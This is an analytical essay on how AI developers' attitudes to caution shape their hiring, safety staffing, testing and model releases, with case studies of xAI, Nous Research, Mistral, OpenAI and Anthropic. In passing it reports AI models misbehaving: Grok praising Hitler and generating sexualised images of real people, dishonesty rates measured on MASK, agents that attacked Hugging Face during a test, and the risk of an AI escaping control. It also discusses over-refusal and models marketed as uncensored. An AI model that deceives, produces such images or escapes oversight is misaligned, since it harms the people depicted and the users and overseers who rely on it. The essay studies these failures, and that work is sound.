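Many landowners in Australia could have imported wild rabbits. In 1859 the grazier Thomas Austin did, expecting a few to do little harm, and they became the country's most reviled pest. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses his story to illustrate a general problem. When any one of several people can take a step that affects everybody, the person who most overestimates its value is the one who takes it. The more people who could act, the larger the biggest overestimate is likely to be.

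Suppose that several developers could each release a powerful model, and that releasing it would do more harm than good. Its true value is −1, on a scale where 1 is the standard deviation of a developer's error. Each developer sees the true value plus an error of its own, drawn from a normal distribution centred on zero, and goes ahead if the result is above zero. A developer therefore makes the wrong decision when its error is greater than 1, which happens with probability *p* = 0.159. The chance that at least one of *N* developers goes ahead is

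1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

The chance that at least one developer goes ahead is 16 per cent with one developer, 58 per cent with five and 97 per cent with twenty. All the developers in this example want what is best for everyone, none is reckless or biased, and the typical one gets the answer right. This makes the unilateralist's curse different from the prisoner's dilemma that Axios describes, in which each laboratory hurries because slowing down alone would hurt its interests. Real developers face both problems, since a company that expects to earn billions from a release will go ahead on a less favourable estimate of its value to everyone.

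The calculation also assumes that developers' errors are independent. In practice they are not, because developers read the same papers, hire from one another and run similar tests. If they all made exactly the same error, twenty developers would be no more dangerous than one. The middle column below shows the results when any two developers' errors have a correlation of 0.5. The last column uses independent errors again but adds a founder who rejects caution and overestimates the value of release by 1 on average.

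| Developers able to act | Independent errors | Errors correlated at 0.5 | Independent errors, one overconfident founder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 16% | 50% |
| 5 | 58% | 41% | 75% |
| 20 | 97% | 65% | 98% |

A founder's beliefs matter most when few companies can build the technology. If the overconfident founder is the only one able to act, he roughly triples the chance of a harmful release. With five developers, he raises it from 58 to 75 per cent. With twenty, he hardly makes a difference, because somebody would almost certainly misjudge the release anyway.

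### How many developers can act

Only a handful of companies can afford to train a frontier model. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, estimated in 2024 that the cost of training the most expensive models had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016 and would pass a billion dollars by 2027. The usual objection, that the figure for twenty actors is therefore irrelevant, is largely right for now. But on the figures above, each founder's judgment matters more in a small field, so having few developers weakens the unilateralist's curse without making founders who reject caution any safer.

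The barrier to training frontier models may also be lower than it looks. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) cites the Chinese developer DeepSeek as proof that moats of capital and hardware "are not impregnable", since it reached frontier-level reasoning with far more efficient training. This somewhat overstates the case, because DeepSeek's figure of under $6 million covered only the final training run of one model, not the research and failed experiments before it. Still, any fixed level of ability gets cheaper to reach as algorithms and chips improve. A model that five companies can train this year may be within reach of twenty in a few years. If its dangers depend on what it can do rather than on how it ranks against other models, the number of companies able to cause harm will rise.

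The unilateralist's curse applies only when one actor is enough to do the damage. That is true of published model weights, which nobody can recall, and of an AI that escapes control. It is much less true of a faulty product that harms only the company's own customers.

The companies able to build advanced AI are also a self-selected sample of opinion. Bostrom and colleagues point out that some people lack the means to do something because they thought it was a bad idea and never acquired them. Somebody who believed in 2015 that advanced AI would probably be a disaster had a good reason not to found a company to build it, though a few worried people did so anyway, hoping to build it more safely than others would. Polling developers could therefore overstate support for going ahead.

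Bostrom and colleagues suggest that each actor should set a higher threshold for acting. In one version of their model, good and bad initiatives are equally likely. If two developers could each act, either should go ahead only if it estimates the initiative's value at more than 0.54. With four developers, the threshold should be 1. A founder who is more optimistic than all his rivals should wonder whether he has seen something they missed or made the largest mistake. Bostrom and colleagues also suggest voting or deferring to existing institutions, and point to the biologists who agreed in 1974 to suspend experiments with recombinant DNA until they could settle safety rules together.

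Accelerationists will object that progress has often come from people who ignored their peers. Bostrom and colleagues take this seriously and discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. They answer that people may be more likely to remember the mavericks who succeeded than the larger number who did harm, and that in past centuries excessive deference to authority may have offset the unilateralist's curse. Neither condition obviously holds in an industry that already admires founders for defying convention.

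A second objection is stronger because it uses the same arithmetic. If any one of several bodies can block a useful technology, the most pessimistic one decides, and people lose things they should have had. Vitalik Buterin's proposed switch for AI chips has this weakness because three international bodies must all give permission every week. If keeping the chips running is truly worth +1, and each body errs independently as the developers did, the chance that at least one wrongly refuses in any given week is 40 per cent. Requiring only two of the three signatures would cut that to about 7 per cent.

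## Hiring, safety staff and departures

A founder who is more eager than his rivals to release a model still needs other people to build it, and some of them may object. If he rejects caution, that could affect who applies and whom his managers hire. It could also affect how many employees look for dangers, whether they can stop a release, and how long they stay.

Self-selection alone could change a workforce substantially, even if the founder never asked applicants about AI risk. Suppose that 30 per cent of qualified engineers worry seriously about AI risk, and that three quarters of those would refuse to work for a founder who mocks the worry. If everyone else would take the job, worried engineers make up about 10 per cent of his recruits. If 40 per cent of them then quit each year, compared with 15 per cent of their colleagues, their share of the remaining recruits falls to about 5 per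 cent after two years. A company whose leader talks constantly about danger would attract people who worry about AI risk, and its employees might all overestimate the danger.

Safety staff also matter less if company leaders can reject their advice. Under the safety framework that OpenAI published in April 2025, an internal advisory group recommends whether safeguards are good enough, but the company's leaders decide. A larger safety staff would find more problems and be harder to keep quiet, but leaders could overrule it just as easily.

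### Recruiting believers

Anyone who applies to Extropic can easily find out that its founder, Guillaume Verdon, is Beff Jezos. That probably puts some people off and attracts others. But an engineer might want to work on the unusual chips Extropic designs without caring about effective accelerationism.

George Hotz's tiny corp pays outsiders to improve tinygrad, its open-source software for running neural networks, and uses their work to judge whom to hire. This tests programming skill, so even someone who firmly believes AI will lead to catastrophe could pass.

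Mechanize comes closer to recruiting on accelerationist terms. Its stated aim is to automate all work, and its founders publish essays arguing that nobody can prevent this. Someone who thinks full automation would be a disaster is unlikely to apply. But the pay would also attract many people who had never read the essays: TechCrunch reported in September 2025 that Mechanize was offering software engineers salaries of $500,000. The three founders came from Epoch AI, which got much of its funding from people worried about AI risk, so working among cautious people does not reliably make someone cautious.

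Extropic, tiny corp and Mechanize do not release frontier models, so even having no safety roles would reveal little about them. Safety roles matter more at Nous Research, an American developer, and at Mistral, because both publish model weights. Nous promotes its Hermes models as less likely to refuse requests, which gives people who dislike refusals a reason to work there. Mistral presents itself as a European alternative to the American developers, and an engineer could join for that reason alone.

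A count of job advertisements would be better evidence than any of these examples. Researchers could collect archived adverts from every company that released a large model in a given year and remove the names. Two people working separately would label each advert for appeals to acceleration or to safety. They would also record the kind of safety work, since removing spam is a different job from testing whether a model can help someone make a pathogen. Other researchers, who had not seen the adverts, would classify the founders by their public statements.

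If safety work accounted for 4 per cent of technical posts at cautious companies and 2 per cent at companies whose founders reject caution, the researchers would need about 1,100 adverts from each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. In practice they would need more, because adverts from the same company resemble one another. With so few frontier developers, the best evidence might come from a founder who changed his mind about caution. If the proportion of safety posts then changed at his company but not at its rivals, his beliefs would be a more likely explanation than the company's size or products.

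It is easier to find individual employees who sympathise with effective accelerationism than evidence that AI companies recruit people for supporting it. An OpenAI employee designed the e/acc logo, so the movement had at least one sympathiser at a leading developer, but this is almost no evidence of how OpenAI behaves. Even the employees who signed the July 2026 letter asking for a way to slow AI were only about 3 per cent of OpenAI's staff. The logo would be better evidence if its designer also decided which models to release, or if managers had promoted people for holding such views.

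### xAI's safety team

The best-documented case of thin safety staffing is xAI, which develops the Grok chatbot and was bought by SpaceX in February 2026. Its founder, Elon Musk, is not a straightforward accelerationist. When xAI released Grok 4 without a system card, Nolan (2025) pointed out that Musk had warned about the dangers of AI for years.

*Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a February 2026 Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, reported that xAI's AI safety team had two or three members for most of 2025. Similar teams at OpenAI and other rivals had dozens. The xAI figure comes from two unnamed people and covers only the team responsible for preventing major harms, such as users building cyberweapons. xAI was also smaller than OpenAI, but three people would struggle to test a frontier model at a company of any size, because the number of ways a model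 could help an attacker depends on what the model can do.

The reporters also write that in 2025 human resources sent a note instructing the team that trains Grok to ask job candidates whether they would be comfortable working with explicit material. Musk was then urging staff to increase "user active seconds", a measure of how long people spent talking to the chatbot. xAI seems to have wanted employees who would help it win users, whatever their views on accelerationism.

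Safety staff at X, the social network that Musk also owns, repeatedly warned managers that its AI tools could let users make illegal sexual images. They also had trouble finding out which team at xAI to contact. These claims again come from unnamed people. If the claims are true, X's safety staff foresaw the problem but lacked the authority to prevent it, and hiring more of them might not have helped.

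In early December 2025, three senior people who oversaw product safety, AI safety and model behaviour announced that they were leaving xAI. Intelligibberish's *When AI Safety Teams Quit* names them as Vincent Stark, Norman Mu and Alex Chen, and says none gave a reason. Weeks later, Grok users were producing sexualised pictures of real women in enormous numbers. According to Siddiqui and colleagues' sources, xAI had already loosened its rules on sexual material by the summer, so the departures can't have started the change, though they may have left fewer people to resist it.

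xAI's founders were leaving too. Jimmy Ba, who led research and safety, announced his exit on 10 February 2026, a day after another co-founder, Tony Wu. Nolan (2026), in *X-odus*, counted six of the original twelve founders gone and called the exact reasons unclear. Greg Yang had left because of his health, and Igor Babuschkin to start an investment firm. By 28 March every founder except Musk had reportedly gone, according to The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk’s AI company* (2026).

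Ordinary turnover is a poor explanation for this. If each of the eleven had a one-in-three chance of leaving in any year, and each decided independently, there would be about a 2 per cent chance of all of them leaving within three years. They probably had some reasons in common, and safety may have been one. But The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* reports that several of those who left were using money from the SpaceX merger to start companies. Musk said that he had parted with some people to "improve speed of execution".

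### The dispute over "zero safety"

The harshest account of safety at xAI comes from two former employees who spoke anonymously to The Verge. *What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?* (Field, 2026) quotes one of them as saying "there is zero safety whatsoever in the company". He said that engineers pushed their work straight to users and that for a long time no human reviewed it. The other, who had left early in 2026 and feared retaliation, called safety "a dead org". He said that xAI had let the safety team go and that staff made many release decisions in a company-wide group chat that included Musk. Field also found no safety team on the organisation chart Musk had posted.

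Two similar accounts are stronger evidence than one, but both people had left and may have had grievances. "Zero safety" is an exaggeration if taken literally, because the employee who called safety a dead organisation mentioned basic filters against child sexual abuse material.

Musk replied on X that "everyone's job is safety". He said a safety department would be a "fake department with no power to assuage the concerns of outsiders", and added that Tesla and SpaceX have no safety teams yet make the safest car and the safest rocket. thezvi quotes the full reply in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* and calls the examples false. He writes that Tesla has an environmental, health and safety team, and that SpaceX has people assigned to flight safety and mission assurance.

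Musk defended the lack of a safety department without denying it, which narrows the dispute. He is partly right, because a department with no power can reassure outsiders while changing nothing, and engineers should feel responsible for what they build. But an engineer with a deadline can easily assume someone else has run the test, which is why companies that make dangerous machines usually employ specialists as well. Musk also did not answer the claim about unreviewed releases.

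The old team was not purely for show either. In his farewell post, Mu said it had produced xAI's first risk management framework, its first model cards and several rounds of safety training. This does not fully refute Musk, because a team can do all that and still be unable to stop a release.

Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, made similar complaints under his own name in a lawsuit filed in a California court in June 2026. According to Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026), he says that he repeatedly told supervisors the company was neglecting safety, and that xAI fired him in September 2025 before he could give its leaders a planned presentation on the subject. 凤凰网's *SpaceX上市前被起诉* (2026), a Chinese summary of the complaint, says he feared that Grok might stir up discrimination and spread information about weapons of mass destruction. Neither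 xAI nor SpaceX had commented by then.

Kim now heads an AI safety think tank, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). That suggests his concern is sincere, though it also gives him a professional interest in the subject. A complaint contains only one side's allegations, but a court can make both sides produce documents and testify under oath, so the case could reveal far more than another anonymous interview.

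The employee who spoke of "zero safety" made the most direct claim about belief, telling Field that Musk was trying to make Grok "more unhinged because safety means censorship, in a sense, to him". If so, Musk's opinion affected how his company treated safety work. But this is one unnamed person's reading of Musk's motives, and someone who considers limits on what a chatbot may say to be censorship could still want a large team to check whether it helps people make weapons.

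### Rebuilding xAI

After the scandal over sexualised images, xAI tried to recruit more safety staff. Siddiqui and colleagues found adverts for several new posts, including one for an engineer to build models that detect abuse, spam and threats to children. Another xAI advert, *Manager, Safety Operations*, is for someone to lead the analysts who train Grok to enforce the terms of service. It lists "minimizing existential risks" among the benefits of the job, though the work is mostly content moderation. These adverts are evidence that xAI does not refuse on principle to employ safety specialists, although they do not show that it hired anyone.

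In March, Musk said that xAI "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it (Bloomberg, *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs*, 2026). In June the company put Jack Garabedian, an engineer from SpaceX's Starlink satellite service, in charge of the hundreds of people who train Grok (Bloomberg, *Musk’s xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team*, 2026). By September the company was advertising better safeguards in a new model, Grok 4.7 (Deutscher, *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*, 2026).

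The unit is now called SpaceX Super Intelligence, its third rebrand this year, according to *Теперь не SpaceXAI, а SpaceX Super Intelligence. Разработчиков Grok переименовали* (2026). A new name and a new manager reveal very little about safety. The upgrades to Grok are more relevant, but a company can improve a model's safeguards without giving anyone the power to delay its release. The number of people who now test Grok for serious dangers, and whom they report to, would be much better evidence of change.

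### Departures from companies that warn of danger

Safety researchers have also left companies whose leaders warn about the dangers of AI. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, signed the statement on extinction risk. In July OpenAI set up a "Superalignment" team to work out how to control systems smarter than humans, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. In May 2024 the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

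Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune in August 2024 that, by his estimate, the number of people there working on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had fallen from about 30 to about 16. If he is right, OpenAI lost nearly half of these staff within months but still had several times as many as xAI reportedly had in 2025.

Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI partly because of disagreements about safety, and Leike joined them after he resigned. But Anthropic has lost safety staff too. Mrinank Sharma, who led its research on safeguards, resigned on 9 February 2026, the same week Ba left xAI. In a public letter, Sharma warned that the world was in peril and wrote about how hard it is to let values govern actions.

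A resignation over safety can even reflect well on a company's earlier hiring, since only someone who cares about safety will leave over it. A company that never hired such people will have no safety resignations. A departing employee's silence is also hard to interpret. In May 2024 Vox revealed that OpenAI had made departing employees choose between promising never to criticise the company and risking the shares they had already earned. OpenAI then dropped the practice. The three safety leaders who left xAI without giving reasons may have had no complaint, or they may have kept quiet to protect a contract or a friendship.

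Company-wide retention rates don't clearly separate cautious companies from the rest either. SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers, estimated in 2025 that 80 per cent of Anthropic's recruits were still there after two years, against 78 per cent at Google DeepMind, 67 per cent at OpenAI and 64 per cent at Meta. Anthropic's mission may help it keep people, but so may a fast-rising share price. OpenAI's rate is close to Meta's, even though Altman had signed a warning about extinction and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had not.

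A company's response to a departure is more informative, because the company has to decide whether the work is worth continuing. OpenAI gave Leike's responsibilities to John Schulman, one of its co-founders. Schulman left for Anthropic within three months, saying he wanted to focus on alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend.

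## Safety testing and release of models

The size of a developer's safety staff does not determine how thoroughly it tests a model or whether it releases the model too early. A founder's views on caution could also show in the choices the company makes between training a model and releasing it. The company decides which dangers to test for, whether outsiders may test the model before release, how readily the model should refuse requests, whether and when to publish a system card, and whether to publish the weights.

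A company's testing and release decisions are better evidence of its approach to safety than its founder's speeches, because anyone can read a system card or count a model's refusals. But a company can run tests without publishing the results, so the lack of a report does not prove that it did no testing. A weak model also needs less testing than a strong one, which matters when comparing a startup with OpenAI.

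### Extropic's chips

Guillaume Verdon started Extropic with Trevor McCourt in 2022. The company designs chips and does not sell AI models. An ordinary chip uses energy to hold each bit at 0 or 1. Extropic builds circuits whose output flips at random between the two, and the programmer can set how often each circuit outputs 1. This could be useful because AI models rely on random draws. A chatbot, for example, assigns a probability to every possible next word, then picks one at random according to those probabilities.

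In October 2025 Extropic predicted from simulations that its design could generate small pictures of clothes with about 10,000 times less energy than a graphics chip. This task is much simpler than those frontier models perform. A chatbot uses most of its energy to calculate the probability of each possible next word and very little to select one at random using those probabilities, so developers would have to redesign their models to benefit much from Extropic's chips.

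Chips cannot be trained to refuse requests, and nobody expects their makers to publish system cards. Even very efficient chips would not let everyone afford to develop a frontier model. Epoch AI's researchers estimated in 2024 that energy makes up only 2 to 6 per cent of the development cost. A chip that used no electricity would therefore save a developer little money, though it would help one that could not get enough power.

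Verdon, the movement's best-known founder, has so far had almost nothing dangerous to release. His opinions could affect other decisions, such as which countries Extropic sells to, or whether its chips would need weekly permission to keep running, as Vitalik Buterin proposed for AI chips. Verdon objects to central control of computing power, so he would presumably reject that requirement, but this would matter only if Extropic sold a great many chips.

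### Nous Research and the refusal score

Nous Research treats most refusals as a defect. In *Freedom at the Frontier*, its 2024 announcement of the Hermes 3 models, the company called them "unlocked, uncensored and highly steerable" and complained that other models "hallucinate an authority's form of morality". The Decoder's *Nous Research's new Hermes 3 AI models promise high controllability* quotes the accompanying technical report, in which Nous promised that the models had no "latent thoughtcrime". A year later the company described Hermes 4 as "unencumbered by censorship". Its complaint is about who decides what a model will say, so someone could share it and still worry about AI.

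In *Hermes 4 Technical Report*, Teknium, Jin and colleagues (2025) describe RefusalBench, their test for measuring refusals. They listed 32 kinds of request that leading models usually refuse and wrote 166 prompts to cover them. Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, judged whether each reply was a refusal. A model earns a point for answering, except in three categories where it earns the point for refusing: harm to minors, exploitation and human trafficking, and suicide or self-harm. The table gives most of the scores, out of 100 and averaged over five runs.

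| Model | Developer | RefusalBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Hermes 4 405B, with reasoning | Nous Research | 57.1 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | 51.3 |
| Hermes 4 405B, without reasoning | Nous Research | 43.2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | DeepSeek | 28.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 24.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 21.7 |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 17.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Anthropic | 17.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Anthropic | 15.4 |
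| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 11.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | 5.6 |
| gpt-oss-20b | OpenAI | 4.8 |

Hermes 4's lead over Grok 4 was so small that a different set of 166 prompts might have reversed their order, but its lead over Claude and GPT-5 was much too large for that to happen.

Hermes 4's score of 57 counts answers in most categories but refusals in the three reversed ones, so it is not the percentage of harmful requests that the model answered. If the 32 categories are about equal in size, the reversed ones carry about 9 of the 100 points, and a model that refused everything would score 9. Hermes 4 would then have answered between 53 per cent of the other prompts (if it refused every reversed one) and 63 per cent (if it refused none of them). The score therefore does not show whether the protections for children work. OpenAI's two open models scored below 9, perhaps because they answered some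 messages about suicide with sympathy and advice, which the judge would not count as a refusal. The judge also ignored quality, so useless instructions earned the same point as expert ones.

Nous trained the largest Hermes 4 from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had already published. Without reasoning, the score roughly doubled, from 21.7 for Llama to 43.2 for Hermes. The smallest version, with 14 billion parameters, scored 74.3 with reasoning. Nous published the weights of all three sizes, so it cannot now make the released models more restrictive.

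Most of the benchmarks that Teknium and colleagues report cover mathematics, coding, general knowledge, reading and writing. None measures whether the model could help someone make a pathogen or break into a network. The added danger was probably small, because Hermes 4 was less capable than the best closed models of 2025 and the Llama model it was built on was already available. But Nous gave readers no test results to check this, and a developer that wants its model to answer nearly everything has more reason than most to test how much those answers could help someone do harm.

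Nous also wants to change who can train models. It did the later stages of training for a newer model, Hermes 4.3, on a network that connects computers in separate data centres over the open internet. The company expects this to make training much cheaper. If it does, more developers will be able to train models on their own, and some will be more careless than Nous. LLM Reference's directory page *Nous Research* lists an even newer model, Arete-27B, with a release date of 6 November 2026, so the Hermes 4 scores may no longer describe the company's latest work.

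### Mistral's promises

Mistral, whose chief executive Arthur Mensch doubts that runaway AI is a real danger, released its first model, Mistral 7B, on 27 September 2023 by posting a bare link on X from which anyone could download the weights. The link used BitTorrent, a system in which people who have a file pass it on to others, so Mistral could not have withdrawn the model once others had copies. The company wrote that the chat version had no moderation mechanism and that it hoped to work with users on guardrails. Paul Röttger, who studies the safety of language models, said within days that he was shocked by how readily the model answered malicious requests.

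Mistral 7B was a small model that probably added little to what a malicious person could find elsewhere. But Mistral released it before discussing guardrails, which is a bad habit for a company that publishes weights.

In May 2024 Mistral signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, along with xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic and a dozen others. The companies promised to publish safety frameworks by February 2025, define which risks would be intolerable, and hold back any model whose risks they could not keep below that level. In 2025 Mistral also signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, under which developers of the most powerful models should test them for serious dangers.

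Mistral has not published the safety framework it promised in Seoul. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with published policies, including xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic but not Mistral. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) still found no Mistral framework in June 2026, sixteen months after the deadline. It also found no mention of dangerous-capability tests for Mistral Large 3, the company's flagship at the time, whose weights Mistral had published in December 2025.

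The institute is not neutral. It organised the 2023 letter asking for a pause, and one of its 37 indicators is whether a company endorsed a statement on superintelligence in October 2025, so a company can lose marks for disagreeing with the institute. Mistral came last of nine companies, with an overall grade of F, and did not return the institute's survey. The grade deserves some scepticism, but anyone can check whether Mistral's documents include a test of whether its models would help with biological weapons.

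Mistral may have done more safety testing than it has published. Companies that sign the European code's safety chapter send their frameworks and model reports to the European Commission's AI Office, but do not have to publish them in full. Regulators may therefore know more about Mistral's testing than the public does. This private disclosure would satisfy the code, but it would not help an outsider decide whether to run the model.

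### Grok 4 and a broken policy

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 without a system card, although Elon Musk had warned about AI for years and called for stricter regulation. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, points out that xAI had promised in Seoul to disclose its models' capabilities and to be open about its risk assessments.

Dan Hendrycks, who advised xAI on safety, replied that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the missing report "reckless". He asked which tests xAI had run and whether they showed that more safeguards were needed. Marks works for a competitor, but his questions were fair, and outsiders could not begin to answer them until xAI published a model card on 20 August, six weeks after the launch.

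People without specialist knowledge could find some of Grok's faults. Days before Grok 4 launched, an earlier version praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Users of Grok 4 soon noticed that it looked up Musk's opinions before answering political questions. xAI apologised for the earlier version's behaviour, changed Grok 4's instructions to address the searches for Musk's views, and published the changes. A tester could have found the search problem quickly by asking Grok 4 about Israel and Palestine before its release.

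xAI finished its safety framework on the day it published the late model card. xAI's *RMF Draft* (2025), from February of that year, had left the thresholds for "a future version". For a test of practical virology, it gave the limit as "X%", with 15 per cent as an example. In the August version, xAI (2025) offered quantitative thresholds that it "may utilize". Under one of them, xAI would release a model only if it lied in fewer than half of the cases on MASK, a test of whether a model will contradict its own beliefs under pressure.

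That limit is lenient, but xAI broke it almost at once. The Information reported in the autumn, based on company documents, that xAI had violated the new policy by releasing a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1. The model card listed a dishonesty rate above the limit. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the watchdog AI Lab Watch, had spotted the violation and accused xAI of "trying to do so quietly".

With its coding model, xAI ignored a limit it had chosen about a week earlier, which makes its other limits harder to believe. The model was perhaps not very dangerous, since a programmer might reasonably care more about whether the code runs than about the model's MASK score, but xAI could have written an exception for coding models into its policy.

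### The sexualised images

Grok's worst documented failure began in late December 2025, when large numbers of X users started asking it to undress women in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. In January xAI limited image editing on X to paying subscribers, then blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothes.

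On 22 January, the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media rated Grok's overall risk "Unacceptable" in its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), after tests on the mobile app, the website and X. The Russian regional site 72news.ru reports that the mother of one of Musk's children sued xAI over intimate images and that French prosecutors summoned Musk to give evidence. Diario UNO's *Qué es Grok, el modelo en la mira de las autoridades* reports that the New York City Council was still pursuing the matter with subpoenas in October.

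xAI had offered a "spicy" setting for sexual images in its image generator since August 2025. Diario UNO, an Argentine newspaper, links the weak supervision to the company's wish to limit censorship. That fits what a former employee has said about Musk's attitude to safety, but xAI also wanted people to spend more time with Grok, and either motive would explain the setting. Neither motive required xAI to let strangers create undressed images of real women, a fault that a safety tester would have found by requesting one such image.

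The scandal does not seem to have changed what xAI puts in its system cards. The *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), published three months later on 7 April, mentions that Grok can generate images through a separate tool. But all the results in the card concern other things, mostly text, so readers cannot tell from it whether xAI fixed the problem behind the scandal.

### What xAI publishes now

The April card also covers other dangers, which is much better than publishing nothing about them. xAI reports that Grok 4.20 answered almost none of the chat requests that break its rules, and only 1 or 2 per cent when the user tried to trick it. The model did worse as an agent, carrying out 30 per cent of a set of openly malicious tasks such as fraud. Its dishonesty rate on the MASK benchmark was 27 per cent, down from 43 per cent for Grok 4.

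The almost perfect refusal record and Grok 4's score of 51 on RefusalBench differ partly because the record is for a newer model, but also because the tests use different requests. Nous tested requests that other companies' models usually refuse, while xAI tests requests that break its own policy. A company that forbids only a few subjects can enforce its policy perfectly and still answer half of what its rivals refuse. Such a policy may even be sensible, since some rivals refuse too much. To interpret a refusal rate, readers need to know what the company asked the model to refuse.

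Grok 4.20 scored 54 per cent on the virology test from the 2025 draft, against 22 per cent for human experts. xAI measured this before applying its safeguards, and has since added filters for questions about dangerous biology and chemistry. xAI gives no score with the filters on, so outsiders cannot tell whether the public version would meet even the draft's example limit of 15 per cent. xAI also writes in the card that the model did worse than people on a gene-cloning test, but the card's table lists the model at 67 per cent and people at 60.

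xAI dismisses the hacking risk on the ground that Grok 4.20 "does not exceed the current frontier of capabilities". This is a reasonable argument for a model that is well behind its rivals, because an attacker would use a better one. But the best models may have stronger safeguards or closed accounts, and an attacker might then turn to the second best. If every company reasoned as xAI does, only the leader would ever need to take precautions.

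xAI gave an early, unfinished version of Grok 4.20 to outside testers, whom it does not name. They checked the model's refusals and looked for deception. The company keeps its newest weights closed. It published Grok 2's weights in August 2025, a year after launching the model, which gave it some time to learn how people misused the model before a recall became impossible.

The company's safety framework has become longer and less exact. On 31 December 2025, the day before California's frontier AI law took effect, xAI (2025) issued a version that still promised quantitative thresholds and stated that it complied with the law. In the latest version, effective 30 June 2026, xAI (2026) makes evaluation "a precondition for release" and commits to proceeding only if the risks are "acceptable". This version mentions thresholds and risk tiers but does not give numbers for them or specify who makes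 the final decision.

The California law requires the largest developers to follow their own published policies, which gives them a reason to write policies they can't easily break. Nobody could have caught xAI breaking its August 2025 policy if it had limited lying to an "acceptable" rate instead of half. The new policy is much harder to enforce, though xAI may have had better reasons for dropping the numbers, such as the difficulty of choosing good ones, and other developers also rely on vague thresholds.

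More recent evidence is mixed. xAI says that Grok 4.7, released in September, lets through only 3.3 per cent of risky requests on subjects with both harmless and harmful uses, 72news.ru reports. In November, security researchers found that a flaw in Grok Build, xAI's tool for making apps, had exposed data belonging to thousands of users and the company. According to Engadget's *A Grok vibe-coding agent leaked sensitive SpaceXSI data*, the company reportedly did not respond until the researchers tagged Musk on X. It then took down its own exposed apps but left other people's open.

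That month Musk also held back Grok 4.8. He told users it needed more work and was "not yet incredible", according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026). He gave no safety reason. A delayed release is therefore weak evidence of caution unless the company explains what it was waiting for.

### OpenAI and Anthropic

The leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic have warned publicly about the dangers of AI, and their companies report more tests than xAI or Mistral do. The table shows what each developer reported for the flagship model that the Future of Life Institute examined, using evidence up to 3 June 2026.

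| Danger | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | xAI, Grok 4.1 | Mistral Large 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tested | Tested | Tested | None reported |
| Hacking | Tested | Tested | Tested | None reported |
| Automated AI research | Tested | Tested | None reported | None reported |
| Deception and loss of control | Tested | Tested | Tested | None reported |
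| Manipulating people | Tested | None reported | Flattery only | None reported |

AI companies do very different amounts of safety testing. Anthropic had nine biologists and two chemists try to get help from Opus 4.7 to judge whether it could assist with known biological and chemical weapons, and also gave the model long virology tasks. xAI relied on published sets of questions, most of them multiple choice. OpenAI compared GPT-5.5 with PhD scientists and sent it to several named outside groups, including the British and American governments' AI institutes.

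xAI does better than OpenAI on one point. For Grok 4.20 it reported a test in which the model tries to trick another model into saying a secret word. OpenAI devised that test, yet reported no manipulation test for GPT-5.5.

Nolan noted in 2025 that both OpenAI and Google had released models before publishing their system cards. That April, OpenAI published no card at all for GPT-4.1, saying it was not a frontier model. The institute found that outsiders finished testing GPT-5.5 only after OpenAI's staff had used it widely for some time. An AI that can hack or deceive could also do harm inside the company, so a test that ends just before the public release may come too late. Testing is itself risky, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking one of OpenAI's tests.

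The institute's reviewers gave Anthropic the best overall grade, but only a C+. The company ran controlled trials of whether Claude Opus 4.6 helped people with dangerous biology, but it ran none for Opus 4.7. No other company in the index reported such a trial for its current flagship either. One reviewer complained that Anthropic had "no independent audit". In June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 with safeguards, and within days the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it on national security grounds. The government may have been too cautious, but a company that warns about AI can evidently still release a model that the authorities won't accept.

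OpenAI and Anthropic don't usually publish the weights of their best models. OpenAI did publish two smaller models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025. Before releasing them, it tested how dangerous a skilled attacker could make them and asked outside experts to review the method. The two models also had the lowest scores on RefusalBench, so a developer can favour open weights without favouring a model that answers everything. Anthropic limits access to some of its models. According to IBTimes UK, only verified users can get Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's model for specialised work in cybersecurity and biomedicine.

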